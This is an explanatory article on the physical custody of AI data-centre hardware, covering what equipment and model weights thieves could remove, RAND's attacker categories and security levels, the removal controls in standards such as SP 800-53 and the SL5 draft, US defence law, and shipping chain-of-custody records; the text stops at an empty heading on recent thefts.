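# Physical custody of AI hardware: keeping deployed systems on site and detecting tampering

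## What can be carried out of a site, and what the taker gains

Physical custody of AI hardware means keeping the machines that train and run AI models in a known place and under the control of known people, and detecting when someone has moved, opened or altered them. The machines range from cabinets weighing over a tonne to storage drives that fit in a pocket. Most are in data centres, some of which belong to the firm that owns the machines. Others are colocation sites, where several firms rent space from an operator and people from outside a firm may have legitimate reasons to be near its machines.

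A burglar who takes AI hardware wants to sell it, while a company that cannot lawfully buy the newest chips wants the computing power. An intelligence service may care only about the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a readable copy can run the model without its developer's restrictions. A competitor may want to study an unreleased chip.

A defence against one kind of taker can be useless against another, so it helps to ask separately whether a machine can leave the site, whether somebody can read its data afterwards, whether it will still run, and whether anyone will notice. The answers often differ for the same machine. A well-encrypted drive may be easy to remove but leave the thief with nothing to read. A rack that its lawful owner ships to a prohibited customer may leave with paperwork that looks in order and run normally when it arrives.

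### From the rack down to the drive

The largest thing anyone is likely to take is a whole rack. A current example is the GB300 NVL72, which the American chip company NVIDIA designs and computer makers such as Lenovo build and sell. Lenovo lists 72 accelerators (the chips, here GPUs, that do the heavy arithmetic of AI) and 36 general-purpose processors, all in 18 flat compute trays that slide into the cabinet. Nine more trays hold the switches that let the accelerators work as one machine. The rack draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Lenovo assigns about 118 kilowatts of the heat to liquid cooling and 18 to air. The drives and network modules still depend on fans, although NVIDIA calls the design fully liquid-cooled.

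The nearest figure for the GB300's mass is the 1.36 tonnes that TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives for the previous model, the GB200 NVL72, which has the same number of accelerators. If the GB300 weighs about the same, about half of its mass is in parts that slide out, since its eighteen compute trays at 29 kg each and nine switch trays at 17 kg each total 675 kg. Moving the complete cabinet takes a crew with lifting equipment, who must first disconnect the power and coolant.

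Prices are harder to establish because Lenovo configures each rack to order. TechRadar wrote in its headline only that the GB200 version could cost millions. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* gives a firmer figure for one subsystem, a Morgan Stanley estimate of $49,860 for the cooling parts of a GB300 rack.

NVIDIA says its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. It will be harder to run outside a purpose-built hall because it needs so much cooling. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. But the trays come out more easily, which helps technicians and also anyone trying to steal one during a few minutes alone in the aisle. NVIDIA has removed the cables, hoses and fans from them and claims that assembly and servicing are 18 times faster than in the previous generation.

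The tray is probably the most practical thing to steal for its computing power. A GB300 compute tray holds four accelerators and two processors. It is 438 mm wide, 766 mm deep and less than 44 mm high, and at 29 kg it can be carried by one strong person. It needs 50-volt power from a metal bar at the back of the rack and coolant from pipes beside the bar, but someone who already operates such racks has both. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site, at 2 per cent of the order. A site with 100 racks has 1,800 compute trays, so it would keep 36 spares in a storeroom. Taking a spare does not interrupt any running job, so the loss would only be found in a stocktake.

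According to Lenovo's parts list, each board inside the tray holds two accelerators and a processor. A board is easier to hide than a tray, but the taker has to dismantle the liquid cooling to reach it and then find a buyer with a matching machine.

Storage drives are even smaller. The standard drive in this tray is 9.5 mm thick and holds 3.84 terabytes. The reference configuration has four of them plus a 1.92-terabyte drive for the operating system. A tray with eight 7.68-terabyte drives, the largest size Lenovo lists for it, holds 61.4 terabytes. The tray's cover comes off without tools, but the drives are not hot-swappable, so a technician has to shut the tray down before removing one. A monitoring system can detect a shutdown that has no recorded reason.

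Prototypes do not fit this ordering by size, because an engineering sample (a pre-release chip or board that a maker gives to developers and partners) can be as small as a fingernail or as large as a rack. Its value lies in how it is built. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes how an attacker can strip the cover from a chip to reverse-engineer the circuit underneath, which erasing the data beforehand does not prevent.

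### What stays in a machine when the power goes

Accelerators and processors work from volatile memory, which keeps its contents only while it has power. A Vera Rubin rack has roughly 75 terabytes of it, with 20.7 on the accelerators and 54 alongside the processors. RAND mentions that an attacker who freezes memory chips with liquid nitrogen can recover remnants of the data, including encryption keys, but this takes a specialist. An ordinary thief who takes an accelerator board gets almost none of its former owner's data, while one who takes a drive gets everything stored on it.

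How much could that be? Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) and store each one in a single byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

At one byte per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, so the standard 3.84-terabyte drive can hold three copies. At two bytes per parameter, a common higher-precision format, it can hold one. A model ten times as large, the size NVIDIA uses in one of its projections for Vera Rubin, would need 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or two 7.68-terabyte drives. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models, the most capable at the time, reached terabytes, so the example is realistic.

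A commercial service needs a full rack for speed, because the accelerators have to read weights from fast memory to produce each piece of text, and they do this for a great many users at once. Someone who only wants the model to answer can manage with far less. Four Rubin accelerators have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,152 in total, which is enough for the one-terabyte model and a little working data. A server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes, which leaves ample room. A person who steals the drive therefore doesn't need to steal the rack, and can buy or rent a much smaller machine.

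According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it. One is the computing power to run the model, and RAND put the cost of that in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might infer from the weights. Training a model costs its owner far more. RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

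RAND also argues that the size of the weights helps the defender, because large files are easier to monitor and harder to copy unobserved. This is right for theft over a network, where one terabyte takes more than nine days to copy through a connection that the defender has throttled to 10 megabits a second. Size helps much less against theft of hardware, because someone can carry out a drive holding the whole terabyte in a pocket, and limits on network traffic do not slow them down.

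Whatever their capacity, the drives in a compute tray may contain only temporary files or one slice of the weights, and it is unclear how useful a slice would be. RAND raises the same doubt about attackers who reconstruct part of a model by querying it. Disk encryption may also make the copy unreadable. But RAND warns about copies that the security team has forgotten or never knew of, such as files left over from training or a duplicate that a researcher made for a week's work. An operator who does not know which drives contain weights has to guard all of them as if they did.

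### How hardware leaves

RAND describes a burglary at a Chicago data centre in which attackers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. These burglars presumably wanted to sell the equipment, but others may be working for someone who wants the data. RAND points out that a capable adversary can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself. An owner therefore cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the burglars came for the hardware or the data.

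Insiders can take hardware without breaking in, because their jobs give them a reason to be on site. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's first study, gives the example of a civilian contractor for the US Navy who removed computers and hard drives and resold them. Prosecutors put the value of the stolen equipment at almost $600,000, much more than the Chicago burglars took. Employees also remove devices from sensitive areas without stealing them, either by oversight or to share something with a colleague. The follow-up study is mainly about design know-how, the techniques that make models better, which is compact enough to fit on any laptop or USB stick.

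Machines are also at risk in transit, from cargo thieves and from others who may tamper with the equipment and then let it reach the customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports from 2015 that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment bound for a Syrian telecommunications operator, planted malicious software in it and sent it on. The customer received every box, so counting them on arrival would not have revealed the tampering.

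Attackers can also take discarded drives. A drive at the end of its service life is worth little as hardware, but the data on it may be extremely valuable, and RAND notes several companies that failed to destroy the data on drives before disposing of them. Taking a discarded drive is the easy, low-risk option for an attacker. Often the owner is no longer looking for the drive, because the records already show it as gone.

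In diversion, the lawful owner removes the machine, so the site's guards let it leave. A buyer might, for instance, pass accelerators on to a user whom export rules exclude. The machine need not hold any data worth reading, because the new user brings their own, but it has to run. Since the owner already knows about the removal, the question is whether the manufacturer or a government finds out.

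A state can seize the machines by force. According to RAND, on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Walls and locks delay intruders until help arrives, but in a case like that no help is coming. The seizure is also obvious to everyone. The owner can then influence only whether the new holders can read the data and whether they can get the machines to work.

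An intruder may take nothing. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London left every computer in place but planted devices that recorded keystrokes, as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND insists that encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access, because the intruder can plant something and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

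### RAND's attackers and its five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for judging these threats goes back to RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways in which an attacker might get at model weights. Seven of them come under unauthorised physical access:

- direct access to sensitive systems, for example by impersonating staff or cleaners
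- leaving rigged devices such as USB sticks where employees will find them
- access to devices in other places, such as homes and hotel rooms
- defeating the digital locks, cameras and alarms that protect a building
- penetrating the physical protection of security hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover

RAND reports that almost 12 per cent of the more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies have made public involved some physical element. The 2024 list has no separate entry for carrying the machine away, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "removal of devices and storage" in their longer list of 44.

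RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably withstand attackers in the category with the same number.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
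| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
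| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A technician with a badge and a rucksack may have no budget, but RAND puts such an insider in OC3 because the job provides access and because stopping an insider costs about as much as stopping a criminal syndicate. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A site can therefore have the guards and visitor log that SL2 requires without being secured against insiders. For theft like the Navy contractor's, SL3 is the first relevant level.

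The physical requirements get stricter with each level. SL1 requires little more than an ordinary cloud provider's data centre. At SL3 the site must be guarded or locked at all times, and staff sweep it for intruders and unauthorised devices. SL4 adds more guards, detailed logs of all access and a ban on devices near the machines that store the weights. At SL5 nobody enters without supervision, staff inspect devices rigorously and routinely, and the rules on moving data are meant to stop even approved people from taking large amounts out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The later SL5 Standard is named after this top level.

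RAND describes the levels as a rough calibration tool, not as a standard for sites to comply with. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Opinions on how feasible the physical attacks are also varied widely, much more than opinions on ordinary hacking.

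RAND's scheme is also limited as a guide to custody because it was designed to protect weights, so its levels deal chiefly with the second of the four questions, whether somebody can read the data. Its summary of physical measures covers who and what enters a site in much more detail than what leaves. The closest it comes to requiring a stocktake is at SL2, where the general hardware rules require staff to report lost or stolen devices and the organisation to be able to see and track everything on its network. Network tracking would miss a spare tray on a storeroom shelf. A company could therefore protect its weights very well by these measures and still lose a few million dollars' worth of accelerators to a thief with no interest in the model.

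## Which security standards cover the custody of AI hardware

RAND's levels help an operator decide how much protection a site needs, but no auditor can certify a site against them. An operator who wants an outside check, or a customer who wants proof of what a colocation landlord does, needs a published standard. The common standards focus mainly on information and treat hardware as its container. Their requirements for removing a tray or drive from a site often take up only a line or two of a very long document.

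### Removal controls in SP 800-53

The most detailed rules are in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control has a code, such as PE-3 for physical access, and may have numbered enhancements. Many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as which components the control covers or how often staff must do something. NIST has selected three sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. A control outside all three applies only if somebody chooses to add it.

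PE-3 requires a site to check people's authorisation at its entrances, control who goes in and out, and keep a log. A technician with a valid badge would pass these checks while wheeling a spare compute tray out of the storeroom. The tray itself falls under PE-16, on delivery and removal, which requires the organisation to authorise and control the components that enter and leave the building, and to keep records of them. All three baselines include PE-16, but the organisation decides which types of component the control covers. If the organisation specifies "servers", a loose accelerator board may not be covered.

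PE-16 does not specify how a site would detect a tray leaving without authorisation, but two other controls address this. The enhancement PE-3(2) has staff check at the perimeter for information or components being removed. PE-20 calls for tracking chosen assets around the site with location technology such as tags. Neither is in any baseline, so a site can fully meet the high baseline, with a sign-out form for every tray, without anyone checking at the exit for trays that lack one.

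Most of the other enhancements to PE-3 are optional in the same way. They cover round-the-clock guards, lockable casings, anti-tamper devices, barriers and vestibules (small lobbies between two interlocking doors). Only PE-3(1), which requires separate authorisation for the room that holds the machines, is included in a baseline, and only in the high one. The stocktake comes under CM-8, which requires an inventory of components at every level but lets the organisation decide how often to review it. If the review is annual, the theft of a tray could go unnoticed for almost a year.

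The controls are stricter for drives than for trays, because drives hold information. MP-6 requires the organisation to erase storage media before disposing of, releasing or reusing them, and in the high baseline staff must also track and verify the erasure. Several of the companies in RAND's examples evidently lacked this control. MP-5, which starts at the moderate baseline, requires the organisation to protect and account for drives during transport outside controlled areas, document the journey and restrict the job to authorised people. An optional enhancement puts a named custodian in charge for the whole trip. SR-12 covers disposal more broadly, including components and documents.

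Repairs matter more in an AI data centre than in an ordinary one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, says that at the density of these sites hardware failures occur daily and sometimes hourly. Each failure is a possible reason for a part to leave, so removals are routine and an extra one attracts no attention. Under control MA-2 of SP 800-53, a designated person must explicitly approve taking a component away for repair, and staff must first erase the data it holds.

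The supply-chain controls SR-9 to SR-11 deal with altered hardware. SR-9, which only the high baseline includes, requires a tamper protection programme, and its enhancement extends the programme from design to disposal. SR-10 requires inspection for tampering. NIST's commentary applies it to components that have been outside the organisation's own areas, so it covers machines that come back. SR-11 is meant to keep counterfeits out, and it would also help against a thief who leaves a fake in place of the real part to delay discovery. No control in the catalogue requires a stolen accelerator to stop working.

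US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53, except to national security systems, which have their own rules. It applies to companies through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. A private AI company with no government customers doesn't have to follow it.

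### The general standards side by side

Operators regularly cite five other documents when they describe how secure a data centre is. Two cover information security management, two cover the building, and one is the US government's standard for rooms that hold intelligence material.

| Standard and issuer | Does it bind? | What it requires when hardware leaves | What a certificate or report proves |
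|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, from NIST | US federal agencies; contractors through procurement rules | Authorise and record components going out (PE-16), account for drives in transport (MP-5), erase before release (MP-6). Exit checks (PE-3(2)) and tracking (PE-20) are optional | NIST issues no certificate. An agency's authorisation to operate shows that an official accepted the assessed risk |
| ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A, from the international bodies ISO and IEC | Voluntary, though customers often require it | Manage storage media through transport and disposal (7.10), protect equipment off site (7.9), confirm erasure before disposal or reuse (7.14) | A certification body audited the company's management system within a stated scope |
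| SOC 2, from the American Institute of CPAs | Voluntary, though customers often require it | Restrict physical access (CC6.4), protect hardware until its data is unrecoverable (CC6.5), restrict the removal of information (CC6.7) | An accountant's opinion on the company's controls, on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) |
| ISO/IEC 22237, from ISO and IEC | Voluntary | Protection classes 1 to 4 limit who may enter each area; the classes contain no sign-out rule | The design or the finished building meets the classes its owner chose |
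| TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association | Voluntary | Grades the building, including its locks and cameras; not a procedure for signing hardware out | The infrastructure meets a rating from 1 to 4 |
| ICD 705, from the US Director of National Intelligence | Binding for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence material | Sets construction, alarms and access; the handling rules for classified material govern most removals | A government official accredited the room |

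The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 forbade anyone to take equipment, information or software off site without prior authorisation. The 2022 edition merged that clause into the control on storage media. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, still recommends authorisation and a log for equipment that leaves the site, but companies get their certificates against 27001. Because an accelerator board has almost no storage media, a lenient auditor could pass a site that keeps no sign-out record for boards.

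The other weakness of an ISO certificate is its scope. The company decides which offices and halls the certificate covers. Its Statement of Applicability lists the Annex A controls it has adopted and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. A customer who sees only the certificate may not know whether it covers the hall with the accelerators.

A SOC 2 report contains more detail, since the accountant describes the controls and, in a Type 2 report, the results of testing them. But a company that rents space can leave its landlord's controls out of its own report, and in colocation the landlord controls the doors. The customer then needs both reports. Even with both, a gap remains, because the landlord staffs the exit while the tenant keeps the inventory. The guards know who may come and go but usually not which trays belong to which tenant.

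The two building standards cover custody only in part. TIA-942's ratings mostly describe how well a site keeps running when power, cooling or network equipment fails, so a site can earn the highest rating with fairly lax controls on people carrying out drives. ISO/IEC 22237, which grew out of the European standard EN 50600, comes closer to custody, but its classes grade only entry. Class 1 areas are open to the public or nearly so, class 2 areas admit all authorised staff and visitors, class 3 areas admit specified people, and class 4 areas admit only specified employees with an identified need to be there. If something goes missing from a class 4 hall, few people could have taken it, which helps an investigation and presumably deters some insiders.

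ICD 705 is meant to stop people from getting information out of a room by breaking in, listening through the wall or picking up stray radio signals. Its construction requirements are the strictest in the table. A private company can't get a room accredited on its own, because a government body has to sponsor the room.

For an ordinary commercial site, it is probably sensible to accept an ISO certificate or SOC 2 report as evidence of general competence and to put the custody terms in the contract, using wording from SP 800-53. An auditor can learn more about custody than any of the certificates show by tracing twenty removal records to the inventory, then picking twenty serial numbers from the inventory and asking to see the machines. Shipments, prototypes and the security modules that hold cryptographic keys (FIPS 140-3) have their own specialised standards.

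### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level into written requirements. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026, and compliance is voluntary. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit whose working groups include security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and colocation providers. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

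The draft covers only items with long lead times, such as hardware procurement, organisational capabilities that take years to develop, and construction of facilities like shielded halls, which cannot be built in six months. It is an overlay, meaning it takes existing SP 800-53 controls, fills in the details they leave open and adds guidance for one setting. It does not contain a complete set of physical controls, and Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many more.

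The draft divides a site into zones by whether systems there have a network path to protected information, such as model weights or cryptographic keys. Any system with such a path must be inside a Red Zone, a hardened space with a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling. Systems in a Black Zone have no such path. The Red Zones contain a network with no outside connection. Within that network, Weight Enclaves separate the systems that read the weights directly from everything else. A single enclave cannot span two buildings.

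These boundaries suit information better than hardware. An operator could reasonably class a storeroom of unused spare trays as a Black Zone, because the trays have no network connection. But they will go into the Red Zone next, which makes them a convenient place for an intruder to plant something. The draft proposes inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections would catch some altered trays but would not detect missing ones.

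SP 800-53 contains little about physical construction, and the draft takes its construction rules from ICD 705. These rules require soundproofing, radio shielding, filtered power, and intrusion sensors with fixed alarm response times, and they ban windows except where safety codes require them. An operator worried only about theft of weights and keys can use a smaller subset of ICD 705 than one who also worries about sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

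The draft borrows the directive but gives the government's role to the company. The company's own vetting scheme replaces security clearances, and its chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because an outsider learns little from an accreditation by the person responsible for the site, particularly if that person's employer has an interest in opening the hall on time.

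The draft contains only three of the physical and environmental controls in SP 800-53. PE-2(3) restricts unescorted access and comes with a two-person rule, PE-3(8) puts a vestibule at every entry to and exit from a Red Zone, and PE-19(1) deals with stray electromagnetic emissions. The draft also takes SR-9 (with its enhancement), SR-10 and SR-11 from the supply-chain family. It requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data, including the compute cores, and suggests zeroisation (the deliberate erasure of secrets) as a possible response to tampering. Buyers have to ask chip makers for these features years ahead, because makers cannot add them once a design has gone to the factory.

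The overlay leaves the removal controls (PE-16, PE-20, SR-12 and the whole family on storage media) to other baselines, along with the base control PE-3. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's set of requirements for cloud services that handle classified information, which incorporates FedRAMP High. That should bring in PE-16 and the rules on transporting and erasing drives. Exit checks and asset tracking are less certain to be included, because NIST's own high baseline has neither.

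The omission already matters in practice, because the draft makes drives the official way to move weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, which slows the owner's transfers as well as a thief's. When a laboratory needs to send more data to a second enclave than the limit allows, the draft requires encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't define those safeguards. A laboratory that adopted version 0.1 would be sending drives full of weights out of the building, and would need MP-5 and a named custodian from the first day.

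RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities used only for inference, the work of producing answers from a trained model. The design separates the system into strictly partitioned parts and joins them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would verify the most critical components with mathematical proofs and leave out every feature the facility doesn't need.

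RAND claims that such a facility can be built today with proven technologies, although it judged SL5 to be out of reach in 2024. The new design is probably feasible only because it limits connectivity, keeps the software fixed and restricts physical access.

The restrictions may even help custody, since people have fewer reasons to visit a machine whose software never changes, although they still have to remove failed parts. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its design is a guide for building them and doesn't include a standard that auditors could use to certify existing sites.

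### NIST's draft and the gaps around it

NIST has begun work on AI data centres specifically. Its first product is a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, released in July 2026. The draft compares AI data centres with the supercomputers that NIST has already analysed, then lists threats and basic remedies. The threats include insiders, backdoors planted in hardware before delivery, and tampering in buildings that several tenants share.

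The draft's most important passage for custody limits its scope to the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to what they call a "correlative initiative". Those areas include almost every safeguard against someone removing a tray. The draft calls for chain-of-custody records for data on its way into a model, but not for servers.

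Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. Neither a final version nor the companion work appears to have come out by the end of November. The draft is voluntary, but Mondaq expects the finished guidance to appear in procurement terms, as earlier NIST publications did. An operator planning a site now would be unwise to wait for it or to assume that the companion will never bind anyone.

The European standards body ETSI has a new specification, TS 104 033, that also covers the platform rather than the building controls that determine whether a drive can be taken off site. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), its requirements are grouped under access control, data protection, integrity, auditing, incident response and resilience. The services it describes include hardware-bound decryption, which allows data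 to be read only on a particular machine.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reviewed widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). It examined where their assumptions fail in a data centre that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards work for the environments they were meant for, but were not designed with AI training in mind. This leaves operators either to treat such a site as an ordinary data centre or to improvise.

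One of its gaps concerns drives. During a long training run, the system regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure, and each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. An operator who did this would at least know which drives to guard most closely, which would partly address RAND's problem of forgotten copies.

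The foundation's main complaint about physical security is that ordinary data centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray emissions. It does not list removal of hardware among its key gaps, perhaps because SP 800-53 already has controls for it. But organisations that build to a baseline still have a gap where no baseline includes a control. The analysis also assumes a single owner and a single tenant, which makes the problem tractable but leaves out colocation, where responsibility for what leaves the site is least clear.

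### US defence law

Congress has directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The requirement is in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, "Physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for artificial intelligence systems", which became law on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must address risks from insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

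The section itself imposes no duties on a data centre operator. The Secretary must first write the framework and then amend the defence procurement rules, so that companies which develop, store or host AI for the department have to follow it. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* adds that the requirements are also to go into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an assessment scheme that the author expects to cover the whole defence industry. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It requires only a progress update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, which fell on 16 June 2026. A neighbouring provision, Section 1512, does have a 180-day deadline for a department-wide policy on AI security, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

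It is also unclear how much hardware Section 1513 covers. The definition includes an AI system and "all associated components", but every example is software or information: source code, weights, methods, training data and evaluation tools. Accelerators could count as components, and the reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress had some hardware in mind. The Pentagon will have to decide. The law also requires it to weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development, so a contractor could argue on that basis that exit searches are too burdensome.

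The defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 may change some of this. By October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and the outcome was uncertain after the midterm elections (Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*).

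The summary of the subcommittee's proposals in House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains no provision on the physical security of AI data centres, though later amendments could have added one. It does include a programme for reporting AI incidents and a plan to modernise top-secret networks. An amendment described in Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) would stop the defence department from leasing land for data centres to companies that install equipment with Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean components. This amendment concerns where parts come from rather than custody of the hardware. An Army official objected that it would drive companies away from secure federal land.

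Diversion has attracted more interest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to put stricter chip export controls into the same bill. Export controls already bind private owners. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists them for developers alongside reviews of foreign investment and federal rules on sensitive data. For a company with no defence contracts, export controls are probably the closest thing in US law to a rule about where its accelerators may go.

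### An overlay or a new standard

Most people working on this favour an overlay. Thiergart and colleagues chose one because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and can easily adopt additions to it, and because the format shows exactly what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and documenting where AI clusters need something different. In Section 1513, Congress likewise directed the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications and extend its existing schemes as far as feasible. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile also adapts an existing framework, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains.

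The case for a custody overlay is strong because the necessary controls already exist and mostly need to be selected. The overlay could fit on a page. It would specify racks, trays, accelerator boards and drives, both installed and spare, as the components PE-16 covers. It would add PE-3(2) at every exit, including the loading bay, and apply PE-20 to the same assets. It would also set a short interval for the inventory review under CM-8 and require a named custodian for every drive in transit. Assessors who know SP 800-53 could start checking these requirements within a month, whereas a new standard would need a committee, several years and trained auditors.

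The US government's AI Action Plan, however, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson see a lack of established standards made for such sites. The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, but its construction rules have no direct equivalent there. The draft also suggests that ICD 705 will probably need an update and additions before it suits a hall full of accelerators. Such a hall, unlike an intelligence reading room, has to remove more than 100 kilowatts of heat per rack through pipes that cross the perimeter. New text on construction seems justified, and it could come as a supplement to ICD 705.

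An overlay also inherits the assumption that the organisation applying it can be trusted. SP 800-53 lets the organisation authorise removals itself, and ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 likewise cover a company's controls over its own operations. If the lawful owner approves a shipment of accelerators to a prohibited buyer, fills in the form and updates the inventory, it has complied with PE-16. More controls of the same kind would not prevent this. A standard against diversion would have to give someone other than the owner the right to count the machines. The SL5 draft does not do so, and it lets the company accredit its own site.

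## Keeping custody from factory to rack

Most of the controls in SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 take effect once a machine is on the organisation's premises. Before that, a new server spends days or weeks with packers, drivers and warehouse clerks who work for other companies. It may sit for part of the journey in a parked trailer that a thief with a truck cab could tow away. It holds no model weights or customer data yet, so the buyer's concern is that it could be lost, stolen or altered on the way.

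### The handovers

The buyer's main tool against both is the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held the server, when, and in what condition they passed it on. Much of that record depends on the bill of lading and the seal. The shipper and driver sign the bill of lading at pickup, and it serves as the receipt for the load. The seal is usually a numbered steel bolt through the latch of the trailer doors, and nobody should be able to open the doors without leaving traces on it.

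A complete record for one server would look roughly like this:

| Handover | What goes into the record, and who signs | Seal | Next holder's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Serial numbers of the server, its accelerators and its drives, with weight and photographs. The packer and a supervisor sign | One on each crate | The shipping clerk compares the crate labels with the order |
| Carrier selection | Carrier's registration number, driver's name, truck and trailer numbers. The shipper's logistics manager signs | None yet | Gate staff get these details before the truck arrives |
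| Pickup | Driver's licence, number plate, time and crate count. The clerk and the driver sign the bill of lading | Numbered bolt on the trailer doors | The driver confirms the count and the seal number |
| Road | Position, stops and door openings. The driver signs for each stop | Trailer seal stays closed | A monitoring desk compares the position with the planned route |
| Warehouse | Times in and out, and where the load stood. The warehouse clerk and each driver sign | New trailer seal if the load changes trucks | The clerk compares the seal with the shipper's number |
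| Receiving dock | Seal number, crate count, weights and damage. Two receiving staff and the driver sign | Crate seals stay closed until inspection | Staff compare everything with a list that the shipper sent them directly |
| Installation | Inspection result, serial numbers and rack position. The technician and the inventory manager sign | On the server's casing, if the site uses them | The inventory manager confirms that the server reports from that position |

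A signature on a custody log proves little if the signer only copied the seal number from the line above. The clerk at each stop has to read the number off the seal and compare it with one sent directly by the shipper, because anyone who tampers with the load can also alter a list that travels with the driver.

The custody record should include weights and the serial numbers of parts as well as a count of crates, because a count would miss a few drives or memory modules taken from a full crate. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) describes similar thefts, called pilferage, in which thieves take a little freight at a time from a trailer, often over a long period, because small losses go unnoticed for longer.

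Many shipments get far less care. Computing equipment worth several million dollars often moves as ordinary dry freight, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026). Verisk is a data company that owns CargoNet, a service that collects theft reports from the freight industry and the police. A freight broker, rather than the shipper, often chooses the carrier, sometimes through a load board, an online marketplace where trucking companies bid for work.

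### Thefts since 2024

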